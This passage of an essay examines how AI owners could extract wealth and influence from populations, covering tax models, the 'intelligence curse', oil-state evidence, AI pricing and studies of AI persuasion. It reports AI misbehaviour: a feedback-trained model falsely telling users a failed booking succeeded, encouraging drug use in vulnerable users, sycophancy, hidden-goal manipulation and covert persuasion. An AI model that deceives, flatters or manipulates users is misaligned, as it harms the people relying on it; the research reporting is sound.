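| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 67% | 33% | 22% | 11% |
| 5 | 83% | 17% | 14% | 3% |
| 12 | 92% | 8% | 7% | 0.6% |

All the columns after the total rate are percentages of what people would produce untaxed. Twelve takers leave people almost nothing and together collect less than a third of what one would collect, because each ignores the damage its rate does to the other eleven. Olson describes the same problem in democracies. A typical American lobby represents less than 1% of the country's earning capacity, so it has a reason to stop demanding favours only when they cost society at least a hundred times what the lobby gains. Medieval merchants on the Rhine paid tolls to dozens of lords, and some moved their goods overland instead.

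If the twelve agreed on a joint rate of 50%, each would collect three and a half times as much as without an agreement, and the people would keep about 42 times as much. Although collusion among companies selling the same product raises prices, collusion among rulers who take from the same people could leave those people better off.

Each controller might instead rule its own territory. If people could move freely, controllers would have to compete for them by lowering their rates. Suppose basic services cost 10% of a person's output and moving abroad costs the equivalent of another 5%. If one controller charges only what its services cost, the others can't charge more than 15% without losing people. Olson notes that capital often flees dictatorships for stable democracies, even when it earns modest returns there. Rulers may respond by stopping people from leaving, as East Germany did when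 it built the Berlin Wall after well over two million had left. If twelve controllers agreed to return one another's fugitives, they could all go back to charging 50%.

### When people's work is no longer worth having

Everything so far assumes that rulers need people to produce something. The 50% rate in Olson's model does not change if machines also produce a great deal, because a greedy ruler still wants whatever people can pay. But people use land, energy and water that machines could use instead.

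Suppose a person produces $80,000 a year and the controller takes half. If machines could earn the controller $30,000 a year from the same land and energy, it makes $10,000 more by letting the person stay. If competition from AI cuts the value of the person's work to $20,000, the controller collects only $10,000 and could make $20,000 more by removing the person to make room for machines. Controllers would also stop competing for migrants, because none would lower its taxes to attract people who cost more to house than they pay.

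Obedient AI would also replace the soldiers and officials whose refusals can stop a coup. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this would remove another restraint, because a government that relies on human police and soldiers cannot do too much harm to the groups from which it recruits them. With better surveillance, a controller could also stop a protest before it grew large enough to matter. The controller might prefer persuasion to force, but would need few human helpers for either.

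Workers have not lost their leverage yet. According to Kulveit and colleagues, labour's share of American national income stayed near 60% for more than a century. A narrower measure from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which covers businesses outside farming, fell from more than 60% in 2000 to about 54% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947. AI cannot explain most of that fall, because much of it came before 2012. Economists blame imports, weaker unions and the growth of large companies with few employees.

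The labour share may also give little warning. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, AI takes over tasks one by one. Wages rise at first because the remaining human tasks become more valuable. They keep rising until shortly before they collapse, which happens before automation is complete.

### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) predict how states and companies would behave if ordinary people lost their leverage. They say that powerful actors look after ordinary people because they bring in taxes and profits and can threaten the actors' hold on power. States build schools because educated workers pay more tax, and Silicon Valley companies do their engineers' laundry because the engineers could leave for a competitor.

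AI that can replace workers removes the financial reason to invest in people. Companies stop hiring, and states get their revenue from companies that own AI instead of from wages. Schools, roads and unemployment benefits no longer pay for themselves, so governments let them decay. People without wages also stop being useful as customers, so cafés and marketing firms close. Landlords and energy companies do better than ever, because the owners of AI still need what they provide. The owners trade with one another, and what they produce depends on whether they want, say, territory, luxury or a colony on Mars.

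A common objection is that people will always want some human workers, such as teachers. Drago and Laine answer that demand for teachers is useless if nobody has a reason to pay for the schools. They also think competition between states would make generosity risky, because a state that taxed its AI companies to give everyone an income could fall behind one that didn't.

*Anarchy as Architect*, a 2024 article by McInnes and colleagues, provides a historical parallel. Bronze weapons were effective but scarce, so a small elite of charioteers could dominate everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm many ordinary men. Power then spread more widely, and economic inequality fell. Advanced AI might resemble bronze if only a few actors can afford the chips.

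Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up an average of 11.5% of government revenue in OECD countries, most of which are rich democracies. Oil brings in about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If taxes on AI companies reached shares like those of oil in these two countries, the curse would be taking hold.

The argument explains why rulers might stop investing in workers better than it explains why they would abandon everyone. Rich countries spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom will never work again. Pensioners vote, and their working children would object if the state let them starve, so this spending still depends on citizens having leverage over the state. But it shows that votes can sustain large payments to people whose labour the state does not need.

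*The benevolence of the butcher*, a 2023 essay, imagines 10,000 people who own all the AI and robots, trade with each other and leave everyone else to fend for themselves. Its title comes from Adam Smith's remark that we get our dinner from the butcher's self-interest, not his kindness. A commenter replied that states collect taxes by force rather than relying on companies' kindness, and that in a democracy the voters decide how to use that force. The commenter added that owners also depend on the state, because most of what they have is a legal title that police and courts enforce. The commenter also doubted that American democracy's survival depends mainly on labour receiving 60% of income rather than nothing.

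The essay's author answered that institutions might last for a while out of inertia, but that people in power would gradually discover what they could now get away with. Much depends on who commands the robots. An elected government with the strongest AI can make companies pay taxes, but it may struggle to enforce tax law if a few companies have the strongest AI instead.

### Losing influence without anyone taking it

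In the intelligence curse, powerful people act on their interests, but Kulveit and colleagues describe a process that doesn't require anyone to plan it or intend harm. They start by claiming that economies, cultures and states now serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems cannot run without human work and thought. As AI replaces that work, people lose both kinds of influence. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI can pursue the reward more effectively than people did.

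Consumer spending makes up around 70% of American output, so companies mostly produce what people want. If wages disappear, companies produce more for whoever still has money. A business that insists on human oversight becomes slower and more expensive than its competitors. Workers and employers stop investing in skills they see AI will soon have, which makes people less useful even before AI can do the work.

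One system, such as government, cannot easily fix problems in another, such as the economy. A government might tax AI and use the money to support everyone, but people would then depend on the state while contributing little to it, which would give it economic leverage over them. Companies that profit from AI would also use their money to influence the laws meant to restrain them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people are richer than today but have little say over a much larger economy. In the absolute case, AI-run industries outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some cannot afford necessities. The difference matters for extraction because a person with little influence could still live very comfortably.

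In this account, power may pass to AI systems rather than to any group of people. AI that obeys its operators would prevent some of this, because a controller could order its systems to stop, but controllers would still compete. A controller that fell behind because it kept people employed might lose its territory to one that had replaced them, and the result for the workers would be much the same.

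### What happened in oil states

Nobody has observed an economy that runs without workers. The closest example is a rentier state, which gets most of its income from a natural resource. The Democratic Republic of Congo has minerals worth an estimated $24 trillion, according to Drago and Laine, and nearly three quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Wars and misrule account for much of that poverty, so this case alone doesn't show that the minerals caused it.

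The statistical evidence is mixed. Ross (2015) reviewed the hundreds of studies published since 2001 and found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, had challenged that view. Because oil countries might have been undemocratic for reasons unrelated to oil, they compared each country with itself over time, using data that went back to 1800. They found no link between greater reliance on resources and authoritarian rule, and many of their tests suggested that resources helped democracy.

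*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalyzed the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. It found no strong sign of a curse before the 1970s. Since about 1980, however, countries without much oil have become democratic at more than twice the rate of countries with it, or five times the rate with a higher threshold for counting a country as an oil producer.

Their explanation is that until the 1970s a few foreign companies kept most of the profits from poorer countries' oil. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better contracts, and the money went to rulers. Oil income seems to protect a dictator only if the dictator receives it. By the same logic, a country whose citizens pay American companies for AI might lose its old tax base without gaining a new one, which would weaken its government rather than free it to ignore its people.

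Norway is the usual counterexample. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person, and it remains a healthy democracy. But it was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil. Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, compared 12 countries that found oil with combinations of similar countries that did not. Oil damaged democracy in the long run in most cases, but not where democracy was already strong. Masi et al. (2024) found similarly that income from resources weakens a state's ability to tax, except where institutions constrain the executive. *Ballots over Barrels*, by Swenson and Schmoll, finds that Guyana, which discovered oil much more recently, has not followed the predicted path so far.

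This evidence is fairly encouraging for people in established democracies and discouraging for everyone else. Even in democracies, though, full automation would be a much harder test than oil wealth has been in Norway, where people still work, pay taxes and serve in the army, and oil provides less than a third of the state's revenue.

Rulers can share wealth even without democracy. Oman and Equatorial Guinea earned similar amounts per person from natural resources, slightly over $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014, and each has had a single autocrat for decades. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109 over the same period, while the president's small circle kept the money.

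Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, attribute the difference to rulers' fear of being overthrown. Oil wealth makes it affordable to buy people off, but rulers also need a reason to do it. Oman's rulers faced an organised mass movement that wanted to replace the government, and they used welfare to win people over. Across many countries, oil states that faced such a threat had secondary school enrolment 15 percentage points higher over the next 15 years than those that didn't. Eibl and Hertog don't expect separatist revolts to have this effect, because rulers usually treat them as a military problem.

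Drago and Laine expect a state with an AI army to detect most threats early and defeat any uprising with drones, so it would have little reason to copy Oman. They add that rulers who share out of fear can stop sharing once the fear passes. Eibl and Hertog are more hopeful about that, because welfare systems tend to perpetuate themselves and cutting them gives the opposition a cause. But the risk of opposition would do little to deter cuts if the controller could defeat any uprising.

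### Charging for access to AI

If people had to buy AI from the controllers, the controllers could take from them through prices alone. In an invented example, 1,000 customers value an AI service at between $0 and $1,000 a month, spread evenly, and each customer costs $100 to serve. Competing sellers would push the price close to $100. A single seller would earn the most by charging $550, and half of the 900 customers who value the service at more than $100 would go without it. If the seller knew what each customer would pay, it could set each customer's price accordingly.

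| Pricing | Customers | Seller's monthly profit | Customers' monthly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition, at $100 | 900 | $0 | $405,000 |
| One seller, one price of $550 | 450 | $202,500 | $101,250 |
| One seller, a personal price for each customer | 900 | $405,000 | $0 |

Fully personalised pricing charges each customer the most they would pay. Everyone willing to cover the cost of the service gets it, but customers end up no better off than if it did not exist. Sellers have rarely known enough to do this well. An AI assistant that reads someone's email, bank statements and calendar might know quite precisely what they would pay. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission reported that pricing consultants could already use details such as location, browsing history and mouse movements to set prices for individual shoppers, though this does not show that most shops do so.

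Several sellers in a chain can be worse for customers than one. If separate monopolists supply the chips, the data centres and the model, each adds a margin and ignores the sales that the others lose as a result, just as the twelve takers did. A company that owned the whole chain might charge customers less, though it would be harder to restrain. At present much of the margin goes to chipmakers. In its 2025 financial year, Nvidia kept about 75 cents of every dollar of sales after the cost of making its products.

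So far, competition appears to be lowering prices quickly. OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) for GPT-4 when it came out in 2023, and $1.25 for the much stronger GPT-5 in August 2025. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of reaching a fixed score on a test was falling 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the test. Better chips and methods explain much of this, but a monopolist would have kept more of the savings. In the example above, the single seller's price stays at or above $500 even if its costs fall to zero.

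Two things make these figures less reassuring. Investors have been covering large losses at some AI companies, so customers may lose part of the discount when those investors want their money back. Newer models also use many more tokens on a hard problem, so a customer's bill can rise even as the price per token falls.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that competition is strong among AI models for ordinary work but weak among the most capable models. Rival models could find the software flaws that had alarmed the government in June, so nobody could charge a high price for that task alone. But Anthropic chose who could use its Mythos model, and others could not buy it. A controller whose best AI can design drugs or trade shares may earn more by using it than by selling it. This is why Drago and Laine expect AI companies to move into other industries.

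Customers who depend on one supplier are easier to exploit. If switching to another model would cost a company $2 million in new software and training, its supplier can raise the bill by almost that much without losing the company. Even with strong reasons to hurry, the Pentagon allowed itself up to 180 days to remove Claude from its systems. When nobody could use Fable 5 for 18 days in June, businesses that could switch to another model suffered less. Open-weight models give every customer an alternative that no supplier can withdraw, but they limit the price of the best model only while they are good enough to do the same work.

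### Would generosity cost almost nothing?

Some people think worry about extraction is misplaced, because AI could make controllers so rich that looking after everyone would cost them almost nothing. Giving $20,000 a year to each of 8.2 billion people would cost $164 trillion, more than the world's current output of roughly $120 trillion. If output grew a hundredfold, the same payments would take about 1.4% of it. The physical resources needed are small too. People use about 20 terawatts of power, around 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

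Having several controllers helps here because one generous controller might be enough. If twelve shared that larger economy equally, one could pay for everyone with about 16% of its income. It would need the others' permission to help people in their territories, but they might gladly agree, since it would save them the trouble of policing the poor.

At 30% growth a year, however, output takes nearly 18 years to grow a hundredfold, and when it has grown only tenfold, the payments still take 14% of it. Wages could collapse long before that share became small, so people could most need support in the years when it would take the most output to provide.

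In the past, people have often gone without help that would have cost others little. Ending extreme poverty would probably cost less than 1% of world output, yet about 800 million people are still extremely poor. Rich countries' governments gave about a third of 1% of national income in foreign aid in 2024, less than half of their long-standing target of 0.7%. They spend around a fifth of national income on pensions, health care and other social programmes for their own people, who can vote. The comparison is imperfect, because aid can be hard to deliver and people feel closer to their fellow citizens, but it suggests that the help people get depends more on their leverage than on how little it costs. Great power might also change how controllers feel about the people beneath them.

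Rivalry could lead even a generous controller to give away less. Olson thought that an autocrat's appetite for military power had no natural limit, and a controller that expected an attack could always find a use for more data centres. The strength of this pressure depends on how much giving slows a controller's growth. Suppose that two controllers start at the same size and grow by 30% a year if they reinvest everything. If one gives away 1.4% of its output each year and its rival gives away nothing, it will be about 6% smaller than the rival after 20 years. If it gives away 14%, it will be only about half the rival's size.

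A gap of 6% would rarely decide a war, so controllers in a very rich world could be generous at little risk unless tiny differences were decisive. A gap of one half could be fatal, so the danger is greatest in the early years, when supporting people takes a large share of output and nobody yet knows which controllers will survive. Controllers could avoid the problem by all agreeing to give the same share. Cheating would be harder to hide than a secret model, because the people owed the money would notice when it stopped.

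## How well can AI manipulate people, and when would controllers use it?

A controller that wants people's money, votes or acquiescence can often get them more easily by persuasion than by force. Suppose a company wants voters to reject a tax on data centres, and many of those voters use its AI assistant. The assistant persuades a user honestly if it tells her how many local jobs the tax might eliminate, explains where the estimate comes from and mentions that its owner opposes the tax. It deceives her if it falsely claims that the tax would also apply to home computers. It can also manipulate her without lying, by waiting until she is anxious about losing her job and then dwelling on layoffs until she stops considering the other side.

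*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, makes much the same distinction and treats deception as a special case of manipulation that works by creating false beliefs. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) emphasises secrecy more, defining AI manipulation as covertly steering someone towards an objective hidden from them. Most experiments do not separate honest influence from manipulation, so they are mainly evidence about persuasion in general.

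### What one conversation can do

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, which involved 76,977 British adults. Participants discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models for about nine minutes. They moved an average of 9.4 points towards the AI's side on a 100-point scale of agreement, compared with people who had no such conversation. Talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, 36–42% of the effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained.

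Giving the models personal information so they could tailor their arguments to each person added less than one point, although the researchers had expected that AI might persuade this way. Ten times as much training computation added about 1.6 points. Telling a model to use facts and evidence worked better than any of the psychological techniques tested, and 27% better than telling it to be as persuasive as it could.

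The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of a dozen or more draft replies would change someone's mind the most, and sent that reply. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to about 9, which matched a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. A dozen controllers would therefore have no monopoly on persuasive AI, and their advantage would be owning the assistants that people already talk to.

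The methods that made AI more persuasive also made it less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, but the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move people by 16 points, or 26 points for those who initially disagreed, and that about 30% of the AI's claims would be inaccurate. The falsehoods themselves probably didn't help persuade people, since a model told to invent facts was no more persuasive than one told to use real ones.

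Voters' choice of candidate is harder to change. Before the 2024 American presidential election, Lin and colleagues randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to a chatbot that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Their study, published in *Nature*, found that support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of that increase remained a month later. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) compare this with political advertising, which probably shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point.

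Scientific American reported larger effects among about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland. In Massachusetts, conversations about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs shifted people's views by more than 10 points, presumably because few had firm opinions. Chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, even though the researchers had told every chatbot to stick to facts.

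### AI against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, compared AI with people who persuade professionally or competitively. The four experiments involved 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

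| Human persuaders | Points they moved people | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. The AI normally replied with 294 words in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. It stopped outperforming the coached debaters only when the researchers limited it to human speed and length. Its advantage seems to come from the number of claims it can make, and people were almost completely unable to tell when those claims were false.

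Five to ten months later, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. The experiments also used only text conversations between strangers, so a friend, or a good salesperson in person, might still do better than the AI.

AI can also get people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 14,779 British adults. Conversations with AI, averaging seven minutes, made people up to 20 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. In one experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity.

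The methods that changed opinions most differed from those that got the most petition signatures. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their minds but the worst of eight ways to get them to sign. Most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause. A controller that wanted a crowd outside parliament would therefore do better to mobilise its supporters than to persuade its opponents, though the finding may not carry over to marching, which takes far more commitment than signing a petition.

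### Does it help to order manipulation?

Akbulut and colleagues tested manipulation more directly, with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. A third of them read cards with one-sided arguments. Another third talked with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal. For the rest, the researchers also told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as guilt, fear and false urgency.

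Conversation beat the cards most clearly on investments, less clearly on policy and least on health. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when the researchers asked it to use them, compared with 8.8% when they only gave it a goal. But on most measures the extra manipulation did not change more minds. People who were exposed to appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to be persuaded, though the model may have used those appeals more often on people who were already resisting.

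A controller would therefore gain little by ordering its AI to manipulate people, and the order might leave evidence. It could instead give the AI a sales target or a political goal and let it find its own methods. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* cites an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which AI agents with hidden objectives, but no instructions about tactics, steered people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions.

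### Flattery that nobody ordered

An AI can learn to manipulate people even when its controller doesn't want to influence them. Developers want users to be satisfied, and one easy way to measure satisfaction is to count their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. A developer who trains a model to earn approval rewards whatever produces it, including flattery and lies that users don't notice.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small Llama model on ratings from simulated users. In each round, the model talked with the users, and the researchers adjusted it towards the conversations that got good ratings. A few rounds were enough to overcome much of the model's earlier safety training. In one scenario, the model had to book a ticket with a tool that failed, and it learned to tell users that the booking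 had gone through. In another, it played a therapist and learned to encourage drug use or violence when the user wanted encouragement.

Williams and colleagues then made only some of the simulated patients reward this behaviour. Even when just 2% did, the model learned to recognise them from signs that they were gullible or dependent on it, and gave everyone else sensible advice. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Using another AI to remove harmful conversations from the training data sometimes helped, but in other cases the model learned subtler forms of manipulation.

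The descriptions of the simulated patients made the gullible ones easier to identify than gullible people would be in real life. Still, a company's assistant might learn a lot about a user over months of conversation. If it had a billion users, 2% of them would be 20 million people. Average satisfaction scores would not reveal the problem, because the people harmed would be among the most satisfied.

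OpenAI ran into a milder form of the problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering. The company said that a new training signal based on users' ratings had probably contributed. Flattery is still common in AI models, but it has not clearly worsened since. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared models released up to September 2026, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. All of them gave more arguments for what the user was already inclined to do than against it, but this bias showed no trend over time. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), the average flattery score of Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 in version 2.0 to 1.83 in 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in 3.0.

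Competition may not fix this. If people prefer an assistant that agrees with them, a company that makes its assistant more candid could lose customers to rivals.

### Why real effects have been smaller

In nearly all the experiments on persuasion, researchers paid people to discuss a topic with an AI that was trying to change their minds. This is a weakness because, outside an experiment, people can ignore the topic, close the window or use another assistant.

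Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use. They built an assistant and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The others used an ordinary assistant, and some of them also had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

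Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth as much as one conversation with open persuasion, which moved them by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion would have changed the result by about 1 percentage point, though the true effect could easily be zero. The open conversation would have changed it by 21 points.

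This is partly because the subject seldom came up. The assistant mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in its group never saw a mention, even after the researchers added features that encouraged users to discuss economics. But opinions moved little even among people who did see one. A passing mention in a conversation about household budgets is much less persuasive than a long argument full of facts.

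Users also rated the assistant as slightly more biased than the control group rated theirs, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They didn't use it any less during the experiment, but the researchers were paying them for at least ten conversations a week.

A determined company could probably persuade people more effectively than this, because Velez and colleagues changed only the assistant's instructions, did not train it to persuade, and told it to be discreet. However, they chose a subject on which they expected people to be easy to persuade, and they expect smaller effects in a heated election.

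The risk of losing customers roughly limits how much a company can gain by manipulating them. Suppose it earns $10 a month from each user and could earn another $1 by steering them towards its sponsors or its politics. It makes more money overall if fewer than one user in eleven leaves because of the steering. If nobody can leave, steering is profitable even when it brings in very little.

### When rivals want the same audience

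Controllers who want to influence the same people partly cancel out each other's efforts. The pro-Trump and pro-Harris chatbots each moved Americans by a few points in opposite directions, so someone who talked to both would presumably have ended up near where they started.

A standard model of contests shows how wasteful this can become. Suppose n identical controllers compete for an audience that is worth V in total, and each wins a share of it equal to its share of all the money spent on persuasion. Each then does best by spending

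V × (n − 1) / n²

Two controllers would each spend a quarter of V on persuasion, or half the audience's value in total. Twelve would each spend 7.6% of V, or 92% in total, and each would win a twelfth of the audience, the same share as if none of them had spent anything.

In real contests, some controllers have better AI or own the assistant that people use. The model leaves out these advantages, as well as defence. Each side would pay to detect rivals' fake accounts, check their claims and verify who is a real person, which would add to the waste.

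One easy defence against AI persuasion is to discredit its source. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment in which ChatGPT was less able to talk people out of economic misconceptions if they thought it was politically biased. Revealing that AI wrote a message does much less. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* reports that AI-written political messages moved readers by nearly 10 points, and that labelling them as AI-written made no significant difference. A controller would therefore try to convince people that its rivals' AI was hostile to them. If all twelve controllers did this, people might end up trusting none of their AIs, including any that gave accurate information.

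If both sides of a contest rent their AI from the same supplier, the supplier may gain more than either of them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that the supplier can decide which positions its models will argue for. If it let the models argue for only one side, the other would be at a disadvantage despite having equal access to them.

The twelve controllers could save nearly all of V by agreeing to stop competing. They might ban certain kinds of persuasion, which would also help the audience. Or they might divide the audience among themselves and promise not to approach one another's people. That would save just as much money, but each controller's share of the audience would then hear from no other controller.

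### When one controller has the audience to itself

A person whose only assistant belongs to one controller lacks most of the protections that made hidden persuasion weak in the experiment by Velez and colleagues. She can't compare its answers with a rival's or switch to another assistant if it seems biased. The controller also has less need to be discreet, so it can use long, open arguments instead of passing mentions.

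Repeated conversations might then make up for the way each one's effect fades. Suppose a conversation moves someone 10 points and 40% of the effect is left a month later, roughly what Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measured for GPT-4o. With one conversation a month, the person would soon be about 17 points from their original view after each conversation and 7 points just before the next. This assumes that the tenth conversation works as well as the first, which nobody has shown. People may tire of the argument or run out of doubts to settle. In the weekly surveys by Velez and colleagues, the effects of repeated hints did not clearly add up.

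A controller can also withhold information from captive users. If an assistant leaves out a protest or a competitor's lower price, it makes no false statement for anyone to catch. Outside auditors could discover such omissions by asking many assistants the same questions, if the controller gives them access. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Musk's xAI, brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. This came to light quickly because outsiders could see Grok's answers and nobody had to rely on it for the news.

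Captivity is a matter of degree. Someone with only one AI assistant may still get information from newspapers, neighbours and a union. But if the journalists and neighbours all rely on the same assistant, they are less likely to notice what it leaves out.

### Selling things

Sales are the most common motive today, and probably the one that needs the least malice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book from a real catalogue. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored and promoted them in five ways. The last column below shows how accurately, on average, people could identify the books the system had promoted when asked.

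| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy at spotting promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that listed them near the top | 22% | 3% |
| Chatbot that listed them first, described neutrally | 27% | 4% |
| Chatbot that tried to persuade | 61% | 18% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 56% | 35% |
| Chatbot that tried to persuade and to hide it | 41% | 10% |

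The chatbot's persuasion greatly increased sales of sponsored books, while listing them first made little difference. Labels barely weakened the persuasion. When the chatbot hid its intent, it was less effective, but it still sold nearly twice as many sponsored books as the search engine, and hardly anyone noticed the persuasion. However, most people preferred a $1 bonus to the book they had chosen, so they evidently didn't care much which book it was. They might resist more when choosing something important, such as a mortgage.

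Salvi and colleagues note that companies are already experimenting with sponsored content in chatbots, after earlier calling such advertising a "last resort". In early 2026 OpenAI began testing labelled advertisements in ChatGPT and promised that they would not influence its answers. If companies keep promises like this, the results of their advertising should be closer to the second row of the table than the third. The larger the difference between those rows, the more tempting it would be to break the promise.

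AI agents that shop on their own remove the need to persuade the buyer. About 23% of American consumers made a purchase with some help from AI in December 2025, according to an industry estimate that Salvi and colleagues cite. If a user tells an agent to buy a decent washing machine for under $600, the agent can pick the one that pays its owner the highest commission, and the user may never see the others. A rival agent could expose this by finding a better machine for the same price, but only if the user has access to a rival agent and checks.

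### Winning political support

People rarely discuss elections with AI, even though elections look like an obvious target for manipulation. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for the last week of September 2026, shortly before the American midterm elections. About 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for advice on how to vote.

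Small effects could still decide a close race. Suppose half of all voters use one company's assistant, and it persuades 1 in 100 of those users to switch from one candidate to the other. Half a percent of the electorate would change sides, moving the gap between the candidates by one percentage point. A campaign on that scale would require millions of conversations, so employees or auditors would have many chances to discover it.

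A controller might get more from persuading a few hundred officials. A civil servant who drafts policy with an AI assistant raises political subjects all day, which removes the main obstacle Velez and colleagues ran into. Judges, generals and the inspectors who check AI companies may come to rely on assistants in the same way. No experiment has tested long-term persuasion of such people, who may be harder to persuade because they know their subjects well.

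If an AI army made mass support unnecessary, a ruler might want only to avoid the trouble of putting down protests, and could be content if people were entertained and kept apart from one another.

### Weakening a rival's people

Persuading foreigners to like you is difficult, but an attacker may gain just by making them distrust their government, quarrel with one another or refuse to serve in the army. Even messages that cancel each other out can do damage if they leave people angry or confused.

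Known operations have been more active than effective. In April 2025 Anthropic reported that a commercial operator had used Claude to run more than 100 fake social media accounts for several political clients. Claude wrote comments and decided when each account should like, share or ignore other people's posts. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their posts went viral. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite reports from 2026 that covert operations and ordinary political campaigns now use AI to hold text conversations with the public. The experiments suggest that these conversations should work better than posts.

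An attacker can also try to reach people through an assistant that someone else controls. A network of Russian websites called Pravda published millions of articles, apparently meant more for AI systems than for human readers. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of its tests. Later that year a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* put the figure at about 5% and found little evidence that the network had corrupted the models. The two tests used different questions, and chatbots seem most vulnerable on obscure subjects that reliable sources haven't covered.

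This motive should weaken if AI replaces workers and soldiers, because a rival that doesn't need its people loses little when they are demoralised. Until then, governments have good reason to block foreign assistants and fake accounts. This protects people from hostile campaigns but also removes the systems most likely to contradict their own government.

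## How could controllers shape the values of people who depend on them?

A persuasive conversation can change someone's opinion of a tax, but much of the effect fades within months. Value shaping changes what people want or approve of, so it also changes how they judge later arguments. If an AI talks someone out of supporting a tax, she can remember the argument and look for its flaws. But if her childhood tutor always described taxes as theft, she has no single argument to re-examine and will probably say the opinion is her own.

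Value shaping depends more on habit than on argument. An assistant can influence what its users want by suggesting the same few options whenever they ask what to do with their savings or weekends. An AI companion can do the same by responding warmly to some ambitions and flatly to others. Neither has to say anything false, and after some years the people they have changed may sincerely approve of the result.

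### Wanting what one is allowed to have

People can come to want only what they can get, without ever deciding to change their desires. The philosopher Jon Elster called such desires adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983), which is named after the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. A Stoic who trains himself to need little may end up with the same desires, but by choice.

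The economist Amartya Sen cited a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but only 2.5% of the widows did, although widows were an especially deprived group. Sen argued that the widows had learned to expect very little. One survey can't rule out other explanations, such as reluctance to complain to a stranger. Either way, a ruler who relied on the widows' answers would have concluded that they needed no help.

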